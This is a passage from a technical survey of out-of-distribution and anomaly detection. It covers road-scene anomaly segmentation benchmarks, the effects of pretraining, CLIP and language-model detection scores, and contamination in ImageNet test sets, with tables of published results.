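The large datasets are less varied than their size suggests. Many images in Lost and Found come from the same video sequences, so some are nearly identical, whereas every image in RoadAnomaly21 shows a different scene. *Open-set Anomaly Segmentation in Complex Scenarios* (2025) still finds the existing benchmarks too narrow and proposes ComsAmy, which has more kinds of weather and more complicated traffic.

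### First results on CAOS

Hendrycks and colleagues compared MaxLogit with several other detectors on the same segmentation network. One uses dropout: it runs the network repeatedly with random units switched off and measures how much the output varies. Another uses the probability of the catch-all "background" class. A third uses an autoencoder, a separate network that tries to reconstruct the image, and scores each pixel by its reconstruction error.

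| Detector | StreetHazards FPR95 | StreetHazards AUROC | StreetHazards AUPR | BDD-Anomaly FPR95 | BDD-Anomaly AUROC | BDD-Anomaly AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 33.7% | 87.7% | 6.6% | 24.5% | 87.7% | 3.7% |
| MaxLogit | 26.5% | 89.3% | 10.6% | 14.0% | 92.6% | 5.4% |
| Dropout | 79.4% | 69.9% | 7.5% | 16.6% | 90.8% | 4.3% |
| Background class | 69.0% | 58.6% | 4.5% | 40.1% | 69.7% | 1.1% |
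| Autoencoder | 91.7% | 66.1% | 2.2% | 74.1% | 64.0% | 0.7% |

MaxLogit did best on every measure. The autoencoder's AUPR on BDD-Anomaly was no better than chance, although reconstruction works well for product inspection, where normal images look much more alike.

Galesso and colleagues later repeated the comparison with other networks. On BDD-Anomaly, MaxLogit again had a clearly lower FPR95 than the MSP. On StreetHazards, its AUPR was higher, but its FPR95 was worse, at 23.3% against 22.4% with one network and 27.7% against 22.0% with another. Whether MaxLogit lowers the false alarm rate on StreetHazards therefore depends on the network.

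They also proposed using the network's reliance on context by adding output layers that use different amounts of the surroundings and averaging their logits. The layers' outputs tend to differ for an unknown object, because its position may suggest a vehicle when its surface does not. On StreetHazards, this lowered MaxLogit's FPR95 from 23.3% to 17.6% with the first network. The outputs also differ for some small familiar objects, such as street signs, which causes false alarms.

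### Why the AUPR is so low

A detector can have an AUROC of 92.6% and an AUPR of only 5.4% because so few pixels are anomalous. On average, about 7,600 of the 921,600 pixels in a BDD-Anomaly image belong to an anomaly. At the threshold for FPR95, MaxLogit detects about 7,300 of the anomalous pixels but also flags 14% of the normal ones, or 128,000. Only about 5% of the pixels it flags are anomalous.

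Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the low AUPR to this imbalance, but imbalance can't fully explain it, because a perfect detector has an AUPR of 100% however rare anomalies are. On RoadObstacle21, where obstacles cover 0.12% of the image, the best detector that Chan and colleagues tested reached 85.1%, though that test is easier in one respect because it ignores everything outside the road. An AUPR of 5.4% means that many normal pixels have higher anomaly scores than most anomalous pixels.

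Many of these pixels lie on the borders between familiar objects. At the edge of a car, the network may be unsure whether a pixel belongs to the car or the road, which lowers the MSP as it does for a dog that could be either of two breeds. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that one class "hands off" to the other at the border while the maximum logit stays about the same. But the hand-off is imperfect, and MaxLogit still produces many false alarms at borders, though fewer than the MSP.

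Even thin borders contain many pixels. If the outlines in an image have a total length of 5,000 pixels and the uncertain band is 3 pixels wide, the band contains 15,000 pixels, twice as many as the average anomaly in BDD-Anomaly contains.

### The effect of averaging over images

Hendrycks and colleagues calculated each metric for each image and averaged the results, because all the pixels together would not fit in memory. This changes what FPR95 measures, since each image gets its own threshold.

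Suppose an unknown object scores 3 in a daytime image, where no normal pixel scores above 2. In a night image of the same size, all scores are 2 points higher, so the object scores 5 and normal pixels score up to 4. Each image has a threshold that perfectly separates the object from normal pixels, so the average of the two per-image FPR95 values is 0%. But a car needs one threshold for both images. To catch both objects, that threshold can be no higher than 3, which flags normal pixels in the night image that score between 3 and 4. If half of the night image's normal pixels score in that range, the FPR95 over both images together is 25%.

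The published false alarm rates are therefore probably too low for a detector with a fixed threshold. Averaging over images instead of pooling their pixels could raise or lower AUPR. Averaging gives an image with a tiny obstacle as much weight as one with a large truck, whereas pooling gives more weight to large objects, which are usually easier to find. Every test image contains an anomaly, so the test does not measure how often a detector raises an alarm on an ordinary street.

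### Counting objects instead of pixels

Pooled pixel metrics can hide missed objects. If a scene contains a cow of 100,000 pixels and a box of 500, a detector that finds only the cow catches 99.5% of the anomalous pixels but misses one of the two objects. Chan and colleagues therefore also count connected regions.

To decide whether a detector has found an object, they take all the predicted regions that touch it. They divide the number of pixels in the overlap by the number covered by the object or the predictions, ignoring pixels that correctly cover another anomaly. Suppose a predicted region covers 400 of the box's 500 pixels and 300 pixels of road. The result is 400 / (500 + 300) = 0.5, so the box counts as found if the cutoff is 0.25 but not if it is 0.75. A predicted region counts as a false alarm if too little of it lies on anomalies. The F1 score combines the two kinds of error:

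F1 = 2 × found / (2 × found + missed + false alarms)

The table compares the AUPR with the F1 score averaged over several cutoffs.

| Detector | RoadAnomaly21 AUPR | RoadAnomaly21 F1 | RoadObstacle21 AUPR | RoadObstacle21 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 28.0% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 6.9% |
| ODIN | 33.1% | 6.0% | 21.2% | 10.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 20.0% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 5.5% |
| Image resynthesis | 52.3% | 12.9% | 37.2% | 9.5% |
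| SynBoost | 56.4% | 11.5% | 70.3% | 40.4% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5% | 34.5% | 85.1% | 54.2% |

Detectors designed for whole images did badly on this task. Image resynthesis redraws the street from the predicted labels and compares the result with the original to find differences. If the network has labelled a sofa as road, the new image shows road in its place. SynBoost makes a similar comparison but also trains on outliers. The maximised-entropy detector applies outlier exposure to pixels.

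Even the best detector in the table would be hard to use in a car. At the most lenient cutoff on RoadObstacle21, it missed 136 of 388 obstacles and raised 151 false alarms in 327 images, almost one for every two images. These figures are also somewhat optimistic, because Chan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best pixel-level F1 on the test set and discarded predicted regions smaller than 50 pixels. When they kept the small regions, false alarms at a cutoff of 0.5 rose from 158 to 758.

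Small obstacles and unfamiliar road surfaces cause many of the errors. Leaves, cracks, gravel or a wet road can trigger false alarms. On another dataset, where the obstacles are small and barely visible, SynBoost missed 1,100 of 1,203.

### Training on pasted or generated outliers

The usual way to train on outliers is to paste them into street scenes:

1. Cut an object out of an unrelated photograph, leaving out any class that the network should know.
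2. Paste it into a training image.
3. Train the network to label the street pixels correctly and to be unsure about the pasted ones.

Blum and colleagues objected in 2019 that such methods assume a large collection of outliers, which they considered unrealistic when anything might appear on the road. The results on RoadAnomaly21 and RoadObstacle21 weaken that objection, since the detector that did best on both trained on outliers. On the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found, however, it did worse than SynBoost, with an AUPR of 44.3% compared with 64.9%.

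With pasted objects, the network may also learn to recognise the edges of the cut-outs, the same problem that Hendrycks and colleagues found in Fishyscapes. *Learning to generate training datasets for robust semantic segmentation* (Hariat, Laurent and colleagues, 2023) generates the whole image instead. It trains a network to turn a map of labels into a street scene, then adds shapes such as bears, deer and rocks to the map. The generator draws the strange object and the street together, and a second network learns from these images to detect anomalies and segmentation errors. The generator runs only during training, whereas resynthesis methods need one for every image from the car's camera.

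### Scoring whole regions

Newer segmentation networks such as Mask2Former propose a set of regions and classify each one. For region n, the network outputs a mask value mₙ(x) between 0 and 1, which indicates how strongly pixel x belongs to the region, and a probability pₙ(c) for each class c. The network can also assign a region to "no object". The score of class c at pixel x is

s_c(x) = Σₙ pₙ(c) · mₙ(x)

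A simple anomaly score is 1 minus the largest class score. Suppose a car pixel has a mask value of 0.95 in a region that is 98% likely to be a car. Its class score is 0.93 and its anomaly score is 0.07. A sofa may also get its own region, with a mask value of 0.9. If no known class is more than 20% likely for that region, the anomaly score is at least 0.82. Since every pixel in a region shares the same class probabilities, the scores are less patchy than those of a network that classifies each pixel separately.

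Borders are still a problem for this score. A pixel half in the car region and half in the road region has a score of about 0.49 for each class, so its anomaly score is 0.51. RbA, short for "rejected by all", avoids this by adding up the class scores, with some rescaling. The border pixel's two scores sum to 0.98, so its anomaly score is low. The sofa still gets a high anomaly score if its class scores have a low sum.

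*Anomaly Detection On Road Anomaly* lists published results as of August 2025 on an earlier, smaller version of RoadAnomaly21, where newer detectors score much higher. Standardised max logits, which adjusts MaxLogit for the typical logits of each class, has an average precision (a common way to calculate AUPR) of 25.8%. SynBoost reaches 41.8%, and the mask-based detectors Mask2Anomaly and RbA reach 79.7% and 90.3%. Region scoring probably explains only part of the gain, since the underlying networks and training data also differ. A nearest-neighbour detector, which compares features instead of scoring regions, reaches 85.6%.

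### Using foundation models to outline objects

Large pretrained models may make special training unnecessary. SAM 2 is a general segmentation model that outlines the part of an image indicated by a prompt, such as a point or a box. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) prompts it to outline the road and derives anomaly scores from SAM 2's confidence. A second model estimates the depth of each pixel from the same image. Neither model is trained on driving scenes or outliers for this task.

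The results depend heavily on the prompt. On SOS, a set of street obstacles, the AUPR was 7.1% with a single point, 18.9% with three points on the road and two off it, and 93.3% when the prompt also included a box. On Lost and Found, the corresponding figures were 4.5%, 24.5% and 71.1%. So although the method needs no training, it depends on knowing roughly where the road is. That is a reasonable assumption for a fixed camera on a straight road, but probably less so at a junction.

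In *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models*, Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025) test whether pretrained models that others have fine-tuned for segmentation can distinguish unknown regions without seeing any outliers. They call the results promising.

### Recent scores and use in vehicles

The best pixel-level scores on the SegmentMeIfYouCan benchmark are now well above those of 2021, but the figures differ between unofficial lists. In June 2026, Wizwand, a website that collects published results, listed the highest average precision as 93.8% on RoadAnomaly21 and 95.3% on RoadObstacle21. Its *SegmentMeIfYouCan* page had listed 96.3% and 94.2% in April. In both lists, the best detectors score about 10 points above the maximised-entropy detector.

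Detectors are worse at outlining whole objects. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that Mask2Anomaly's average overlap with the objects in RoadAnomaly21 is 60.4%, by the measure Chan and colleagues introduced. The paper's own method improves on Mask2Anomaly's AUPR on that dataset by 6.4 points. On Fishyscapes Static, it raises the AUROC by only 0.4 points, to 98.7%, which leaves little room to compare newer detectors by AUROC.

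Rankings also depend on the metric. In 2024, the method in *Open-World Semantic Segmentation Including Class Similarity* ranked first on the official leaderboard for FPR95 but fourth for AUPR and sixth for overlap.

All these scores come from recorded or simulated images, not from cars relying on a detector in traffic. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark "cannot certify fitness for real-world deployment", because its images cover only a small part of what a car might encounter. Speed is another obstacle, and *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) tries to make one detector efficient enough for autonomous vehicles.

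A car can also look for obstacles without recognising them as unfamiliar. The original Lost and Found method used two cameras to measure the shape of the road and find anything that stood out from it, though noisy depth measurements caused false alarms in some versions. *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* combined this geometry with a neural network that analyses appearance, so the system could detect a small box by its height as well as its looks.

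## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with large pretrained models

Most of the detectors described above use a network trained only on data for its own task. Developers now often pretrain a network on a large general dataset and then fine-tune it, or train it more briefly on the task itself. Pretraining makes unfamiliar inputs easier to detect, but the pretraining data may already include many of the things the network is supposed to flag.

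### Pretraining on ImageNet

In 2018, Kaiming He and colleagues reported that image networks trained from scratch could match the accuracy of pretrained ones if trained for long enough. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) tested whether pretraining still helped in other ways. They pretrained a network for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1K images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 for 10 epochs. The comparison network trained only on the CIFAR images, for 100 epochs. Both used the MSP as the score, and the anomalies came from the outlier exposure paper.

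| Task | AUROC, from scratch | AUROC, pretrained | AUROC gain, in points | AUPR, from scratch | AUPR, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 91.5% | 94.5% | 3.0 | 63.4% | 73.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 69.4% | 83.1% | 13.7 | 29.7% | 52.7% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 71.8% | 73.9% | 2.1 | 30.8% | 31.0% |

Pretraining raises AUROC on CIFAR-100 by nearly as much as outlier exposure did in 2018. Both methods use a second dataset, but pretraining uses it to train the network on more classes, while outlier exposure uses it to train the network to give low-confidence predictions on outliers.

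Pretraining barely helped on Tiny ImageNet, the only task for which Hendrycks and colleagues removed the overlapping classes from the pretraining data in this experiment. They count 153 classes in ImageNet-1K that are related to CIFAR-10, so the pretrained network had seen many extra pictures of dogs, birds and trucks. Some of the gain on CIFAR may come from those pictures, although the tasks also differ in image size and number of classes. When they removed the 153 classes in a test of resistance to adversarial attacks, accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

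### Pretrained text classifiers

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, ran a similar comparison on text. They trained classifiers to label short film reviews from the SST-2 dataset as positive or negative, then gave them newsgroup posts, image captions and other text from five datasets, again using the MSP as the score. The older models included a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order, and networks built on word2vec or GloVe, which assign each word a fixed vector. The researchers compared these with BERT and RoBERTa, which are transformers pretrained on large amounts of text.

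| Model | Accuracy on reviews | Mean AUROC | Mean FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| Recurrent network with word2vec | 87.5% | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| Convolutional network with GloVe | 84.8% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 93.6% | 88.4% | 30.5% |
| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 88.7% | 43.0% |

Several older models did worse than chance on some datasets. The bag-of-words model had an AUROC of 17% on newsgroup posts, so it usually classified a post about motorcycles or space more confidently than a film review.

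The pretrained transformers had the best AUROC on all five datasets. The paper describes them as consistently best, but this does not hold for the false alarm rate. At the threshold that catches 95% of image captions, RoBERTa flagged 61% of normal reviews, while an average of GloVe vectors flagged 52%. RoBERTa had the highest accuracy and the highest mean AUROC, but BERT would have been the better choice for a user who needed to catch nearly all anomalies.

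Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that varied data and self-supervised training partly explain the improvement. Higher accuracy does not explain it by itself, since the recurrent network was more accurate than the bag-of-words model but worse at detection. The amount of text does not explain it either, since GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion.

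Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) compared ten text models in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* and found that pretrained transformers were less robust than older models when exposed to noisy data. The experiment concerned robustness, not detection.

### The hard CIFAR pair

Outlier exposure had barely helped a CIFAR-100 classifier detect CIFAR-10 images, and by 2021 the best published AUROC on this pair was about 85%. In *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) raised it to 96% with a Vision Transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They took networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, fine-tuned them on CIFAR-100, and compared the MSP with the Mahalanobis distance as detection scores.

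| Pretrained network | CIFAR-100 accuracy | AUROC, MSP | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small ResNet | 87.0% | 81.2% | 81.7% |
| Large ResNet | 91.6% | 83.7% | 90.1% |
| ViT | 91.0% | 91.9% | 95.5% |
| ViT with ResNet layers in front | 91.7% | 92.1% | 96.2% |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7% | 88.8% | 93.1% |
| ViT pretrained without labels | 89.0% | 81.3% | 88.8% |

The Mahalanobis detector had done badly in the tests described earlier, but here it beat the MSP with every network. Fort and colleagues attribute this to the features, which form a tight cluster for each class after pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining data alone were not enough to match the ViT's detection performance. The large ResNet was as accurate as the ViT, but its AUROC was 5 points lower with the Mahalanobis distance and 8 points lower with the MSP.

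The best detector had an AUROC of 96%, but it still flagged 18.7% of normal images when its threshold was set to catch 95% of the anomalies.

To estimate human performance, Fort and colleagues sorted 3,780 images themselves and also got about 96%. Their task was easier in that they only had to remember the ten CIFAR-10 classes. But they gave yes-or-no answers, which produce a single point on the ROC curve, so their AUROC might have been higher if they had rated their confidence. Some of the network's errors came from faults in the data, such as a fox that CIFAR-10 labels as a cat. Others involved vans, which appear under both "automobile" in CIFAR-10 and "bus" in CIFAR-100.

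A more serious problem is that many ImageNet-21K classes overlap with those of CIFAR-10, so pretraining had supplied labelled examples of the supposed anomalies. The last two rows of the table give some idea of how much the labels matter. At similar accuracy, the AUROC is about 4 points lower without them. But even the network pretrained without labels had probably seen pictures of cars, cats and ships.

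A test on bacterial DNA avoids this overlap. The normal data were sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the anomalies came from 60 classes discovered after 2016. Fort and colleagues pretrained a BERT-style network to fill in hidden letters of DNA, using sequences from the normal classes and from another 60 classes discovered in between. With the Mahalanobis distance, this network reached an AUROC of 77.5%, compared with 64.8% for an earlier convolutional network. Pretraining helped with classes that were absent from its data, but the AUROC was still far below 96%. The comparison is only suggestive, because short DNA sequences are very different from photographs and the pretraining data were much narrower.

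### Outlier exposure with a handful of examples

Fort and colleagues also tried a version of outlier exposure that needs very few outliers:

1. Run the normal training images and a few known outliers through the pretrained network and keep their feature vectors.
2. Train a small linear classifier on these vectors, with the outlier classes added to the normal ones. Repeat the outliers often enough to balance the classes.
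3. For a new image, add up the probabilities of the normal classes. A low total suggests an anomaly.

With CIFAR-100 as normal data, one image from each CIFAR-10 class raised the AUROC to 98.7%, and ten per class raised it to 99.5%. Without first fine-tuning the network on CIFAR-100, the figures were 88.7% and 95.7%.

These outliers came from the same classes as the test anomalies, an overlap that the 2018 version of outlier exposure was designed to avoid. The classifier had labelled examples of every kind of anomaly it needed to flag, so the result does not show that it could detect a new kind. The method is still useful when the same kinds of unwanted input recur. An operator who finds ten of them can add them to the training data and catch most of the rest.

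### Comparing an image with the names of the classes

CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, can classify images without any training on the task. It has one encoder for images and another for text, both of which produce vectors of the same length. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with captions, so that an image and its own caption get similar vectors. Ming, Cai and colleagues (2022), in *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations*, turned CLIP into a detector called Maximum Concept Matching (MCM):

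1. Write each class name into a sentence, such as "this is a photo of a dog", and compute its text vector.
2. Compute the vector of the new image.
3. Measure the cosine similarity sᵢ between the image vector and each text vector.
4. Apply a softmax to the similarities and take the largest result:

MCM = maxᵢ exp(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

5. Flag the image if this score is below the threshold.

Most of the MCM experiments set the temperature τ to 1, which makes the softmax output almost flat because cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1. Suppose there are ten classes, and a photograph of a dog has a similarity of 0.26 with "dog" and 0.15 with each of the others. Its MCM score is 0.110. A strange image with a similarity of 0.26 for one class and 0.24 for each of the others scores 0.102. Both images have the same largest similarity, but their scores differ because the softmax also depends on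 the other nine similarities.

Removing the softmax usually improved detection with ordinary classifiers, as the MaxLogit and energy results showed, but with CLIP the softmax helps. At this temperature the score mainly reflects how far the best match exceeds the average match, much like ODIN at a high temperature. A dog that matches two breeds equally well therefore still gets a high score, since both similarities are well above the average. Ming and colleagues prove that the softmax reduces the share of anomalies accepted if the temperature is high enough and an anomaly's second-best match is close to its other matches.

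With plants, scenes and textures as anomalies, MCM's average AUROC was 99.8% for ten ImageNet classes, 94.5% for a hundred and 91.5% for a thousand. It was 99.9% when the classes were car models, but these anomalies are easy to distinguish from cars. On a harder task with similar classes, MCM's AUROC was 13.1 points above that of a common baseline that uses only visual features.

### Adding names of things that are not classes

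CLIP can also compare an image with the names of classes outside the normal set. Fort and colleagues gave it a list of normal class names and a list of anomaly names, then applied a single softmax over both. The score is the total probability of the normal names. If an image of a truck matches "truck" on the anomaly list better than "pickup truck" on the normal list, the anomaly list gets more of the probability and the score falls.

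| Normal classes | Anomalies | AUROC, normal names only | AUROC, both lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 69.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 89.2% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 93.1% | 99.7% |

For the house numbers, the second list contained only the word "number". Negating the normal names did not work. When the second list consisted of phrases such as "the opposite of" followed by a CIFAR-100 class, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 images fell to 61.4%.

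In these tests the second list named the actual anomalies, which a deployed system would not know. Xu and Ding (2024), in *Large Language Models for Anomaly and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, point out that this contradicts the assumption that anomalies are unknown. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era*, describe several ways to find names without that knowledge:

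- **ZOC** trains a text generator that proposes names for each new image, though it may propose poor ones when there are many normal classes.
- **NegLabel** searches a large collection of words for those whose meanings are far from the normal classes.
- **EOE** asks a language model to suggest likely anomalies, with different prompts for near and far ones.

Choosing these words is like choosing auxiliary outliers. A word close to a class may describe some of its normal members, as "puppy" does for "dog", and so cause false alarms. Words far from every class are less likely to cause false alarms, but they are less help in distinguishing a dog from a wolf.

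Naming the possible anomalies works better in factory inspection, where their range is more limited. WinCLIP compares an image with text descriptions of normal and damaged objects, such as a normal bottle and an anomalous one. It still misses defects that are hard to put into words. For example, one kind of faulty metal nut in MVTec-AD is only upside down, and Miyai and colleagues note that a detector can identify it only by comparing it with a picture of a normal nut.

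### What out-of-distribution means for a general model

If a user gives CLIP ten class names that include "dog" but not "wolf", a photograph of a wolf counts as OOD only because its class is missing from the list. Ming and colleagues built a test of this kind from ImageNet classes. CLIP's training data almost certainly contain many captioned photographs of wolves, so the image is not outside the training distribution in the usual sense. If the user adds "wolf" to the list, the same photograph becomes in-distribution without any change to the network.

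Ming and colleagues define OOD relative to the classes of the task, and Miyai and colleagues adopt the same definition. An input can then be OOD even if the network saw its class during pretraining, so detection is partly a matter of recognition. A network that has learned what wolves look like can distinguish them from dogs more easily than one that has never seen a wolf, which helps to explain why pretraining improves benchmark scores. High scores therefore provide little evidence of how well a network detects things that are missing from its pretraining data.

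Miyai and colleagues go further and say that whether an input is OOD for CLIP is "completely unrelated" to its pretraining data and its ability to generalise. This definition is consistent, but it leaves out whether CLIP can handle the input, which users also care about. Suppose the class list contains "healthy lung", and a hospital gives CLIP an image of a healthy lung from a new type of scanner. The image belongs to a listed class, so a detector that accepts it is correct by definition, even if CLIP's features are unreliable for such scans. In the same survey, they say that medical images are harder for CLIP-based anomaly detectors than factory images because they differ more from what CLIP was built for. The CLIP benchmarks mostly test whether an input belongs to a listed class, which is a separate question from whether the model can handle that kind of input.

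### Scores from a language model

Out-of-distribution detection is even harder to define for large language models, because a chat assistant usually has no list of classes. Its operator might want to flag messages that are off topic, in an unfamiliar format or beyond the model's abilities, and a different score may suit each purpose.

A language model assigns a probability to each token of a text given the tokens before it. The simplest anomaly score for a text of T tokens is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities:

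−(1/T) · Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Scoring inputs by a language model's token probabilities has much the same problem as the density models that rated house numbers as likely. Suppose a bank's assistant receives a well-written recipe, with a typical token probability of 0.25, and a customer's message full of account numbers and misspellings, with a typical probability of 0.05. Their scores, the negative natural logs of these probabilities, are 1.39 and 3.00, so the detector would flag the customer's message and accept the recipe. The recipe scores lower because the model's pretraining data contained plenty of recipes and ordinary prose is easy to predict.

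One remedy is to fine-tune a copy of the model on normal bank messages and subtract the original model's score from the copy's. If the copy gives the customer's tokens a typical probability of 0.15, the difference is 1.90 − 3.00 = −1.10. If it gives the recipe's tokens 0.22, the difference is 1.51 − 1.39 = 0.12. The recipe now has the higher anomaly score, because the subtraction removes most of the effect of how predictable the language is in general.

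A detector can also score a text using hidden states, the vectors inside the network. It averages them over the text and measures the distance from that average to the averages for normal texts, using the Mahalanobis or nearest-neighbour method. The DNA detector worked this way, and its AUROC was 77.5% with the Mahalanobis distance, compared with 73.5% for the MSP. Users of commercial chat services generally cannot compute such scores because they lack access to the model's internals.

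### Asking the model directly

The operator can also describe what is normal and ask the model whether a new input fits. In 2024, Xu and Ding found that researchers used this approach mainly for anomaly detection and not yet widely for OOD detection. SIGLLM, for example, looks for anomalies in time series either by prompting the model to point out unusual values or by prompting it for a forecast and comparing that with what happened. LogPrompt classifies entries in computer logs, and its prompts with step-by-step rules worked better than its other prompts. For video, LAVAD captions the frames, then uses a language model to summarise the captions and give each frame an anomaly score.

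A plain "yes" or "no" gives the operator no threshold to adjust. If too many normal inputs trigger alarms, the operator can only reword the question and test again. If the service returns token probabilities, the operator can use the probability of "yes" as an anomaly score and set a threshold on held-out normal inputs, as with any other detector. Such probabilities can rank answers usefully even when they are too high, as Plaut and colleagues found for multiple-choice answers.

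Answers in words are also harder to grade. To test AnomalyGPT, a model for industrial inspection, researchers ask it whether an image contains an anomaly and check the reply for "yes" or "no". Miyai and colleagues object that a reply counts as correct even if the explanation after "yes" is completely wrong.

Miyai and colleagues proposed a related task, called Unsolvable Problem Detection, for models that answer questions about images. The model should decline to answer if the correct option is missing, for example, if it is asked the color of a red car and can choose only green or blue. It should also decline if the options have nothing to do with the question, or if the question does not fit the image.

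A model that always declined would get a perfect score on unsolvable questions alone, so the benchmark pairs each one with a solvable version and counts a success only if the model gets both right. If a model gets 80% of the solvable questions and 50% of the unsolvable ones right, its score on the pairs can be anywhere from 30% to 50%, depending on how the errors overlap.

LLaVA-1.5 and CogVLM, two open models from 2023, failed completely to withhold answers. GPT-4V did better than the others but still fell short of the best possible score. Adding "none of the above" to the options helped some models more, while others benefited more from an instruction to give that answer when every option is wrong. These models are now several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to how often current ones decline to answer. Still, the results depended on the prompt's wording, which is a reason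 to test the exact prompt a system will use.

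## Testing whether reported gains hold on other benchmarks

A detector's score depends partly on the test images, the network and the training recipe. A gain of two or three points may disappear when another group changes one of these, or it may come from a fault in the test. Several groups have rerun the detectors described above under other conditions, and some of the best-known gains shrank or reversed.

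### Test anomalies that show training classes

ImageNet-1K covers so many everyday things that photographs without any of them are hard to find. In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) checked 400 random images from each of twelve test sets that researchers use as anomalies for ImageNet-1K classifiers. They left out unclear cases and counted the images that showed an object from a training class. The table lists eight of the sets.

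| Test set | Contents | Images showing a training class |
|---|---|---|
| Places | Scenes from 50 classes of Places365 | 59.5% |
| Species | Animals, plants and fungi from iNaturalist | 57.0% |
| SSB-easy | ImageNet-21K classes far from the training classes | 53.4% |
| SSB-hard | ImageNet-21K classes close to the training classes | 41.6% |
| Textures | Close-ups and patterned objects | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | ImageNet-21K images that fooled a ResNet | 20.2% |
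| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs, checked by human labellers | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 110 plant species | 2.5% |

Sometimes the labels overlap. Places has a class called "hayfield" and ImageNet has one called "hay". Fungi, the largest group in Species, mostly coincide with the ImageNet class "mushroom". Other overlaps appear only in the images. A photograph labelled "table knife" may include a plate, and a texture image labelled "striped" may show a zebra.

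Species comes from the 2022 MaxLogit paper, so the contamination affects the results of Hendrycks and colleagues too.

Suppose a share c of the supposed anomalies are really normal images, and a detector scores them like any other normal image. Each of them then outscores a random normal image only half the time, so an otherwise perfect detector would have an AUROC of 1 − c/2. On Species that would be about 71%, which makes MaxLogit's 62% to 63% there look less poor. That figure can't be corrected directly, though, because Hendrycks and colleagues averaged over ten groups of species.

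Contamination can also favour the weaker of two classifiers. In one example from Bitterwolf and colleagues, a photograph of a flying fox has oranges in the background, and "orange" is an ImageNet class. A Vision Transformer (ViT) recognised the oranges, so the detector accepted the image. A less accurate ResNet-50 predicted "squirrel monkey" with low confidence, so the detector flagged it. The test counts the first result as a mistake and the second as a success.

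This example is debatable, since the main subject, the flying fox, is an unknown object. Bitterwolf and colleagues count an image as in-distribution if any known object is visible, even in the background. An operator who wants every unknown object flagged would prefer the ResNet's result. This argument does not justify calling a mushroom an anomaly.

Removing the contaminated images lowered the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate. With a ViT, the miss rate on Species fell by 25.6 percentage points for the MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis distance. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively. Cleaning therefore widened the gap between the two detectors but did not change which one performed better.

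### A clean test set and some blank images

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"), a set of 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. They displayed a network's five best guesses beside each picture to help them remember ImageNet's thousand class names. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes another hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, with 31,807 images from 637 classes.

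NINCO's separate classes show where a detector fails. The best combination in the study, the Mahalanobis distance with a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, still accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which the classifier often misclassified as sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which it confused with bagels. A classifier trained on the ImageNet-21K classes correctly identified 92% of the fur seal images, so the images contain enough information to distinguish the two animals. With the same ViT, MaxLogit had a lower average miss rate than the MSP, mainly because it did better on the easier classes, but it had no advantage on the hardest ones.

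Pretraining on ImageNet-21K may help only because its images include the test anomalies, as the previous section discussed. Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for this effect on NINCO and found no substantial difference between classes that overlap with ImageNet-21K and classes that don't. They also found that CLIP, used without fine-tuning, did worse on NINCO than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, although it did well on plants, scenes and textures.

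They added 17 kinds of synthetic image as "unit tests", including plain black, white and grey ones, and counted a test as failed if the miss rate was above 10%. The Mahalanobis distance failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks. With ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional design, it accepted every black, white and grey image, while the MSP flagged all of them. A broken camera or a covered lens could produce such an image, and a detector with a good average on photographs can still miss it.

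### Rankings on different datasets

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Fahim Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs of normal and anomalous datasets, using small images and the same type of network throughout. They did not use anomalies to tune the detectors. ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance each beat the MSP on 14 pairs, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 12.

When they trained the networks on only 10% of the normal data, the ranking changed, and Mahalanobis beat ODIN on just 3 pairs and lost to the MSP on 9. They attribute this to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few examples. When ODIN and Mahalanobis could use anomalies for tuning, the result still depended on the amount of training data. Mahalanobis beat ODIN on 11 pairs with all the data and on 6 with 10% of it.

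Two toy datasets in a plane show why no score can be best on every dataset. In both, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier each label every normal test point correctly.

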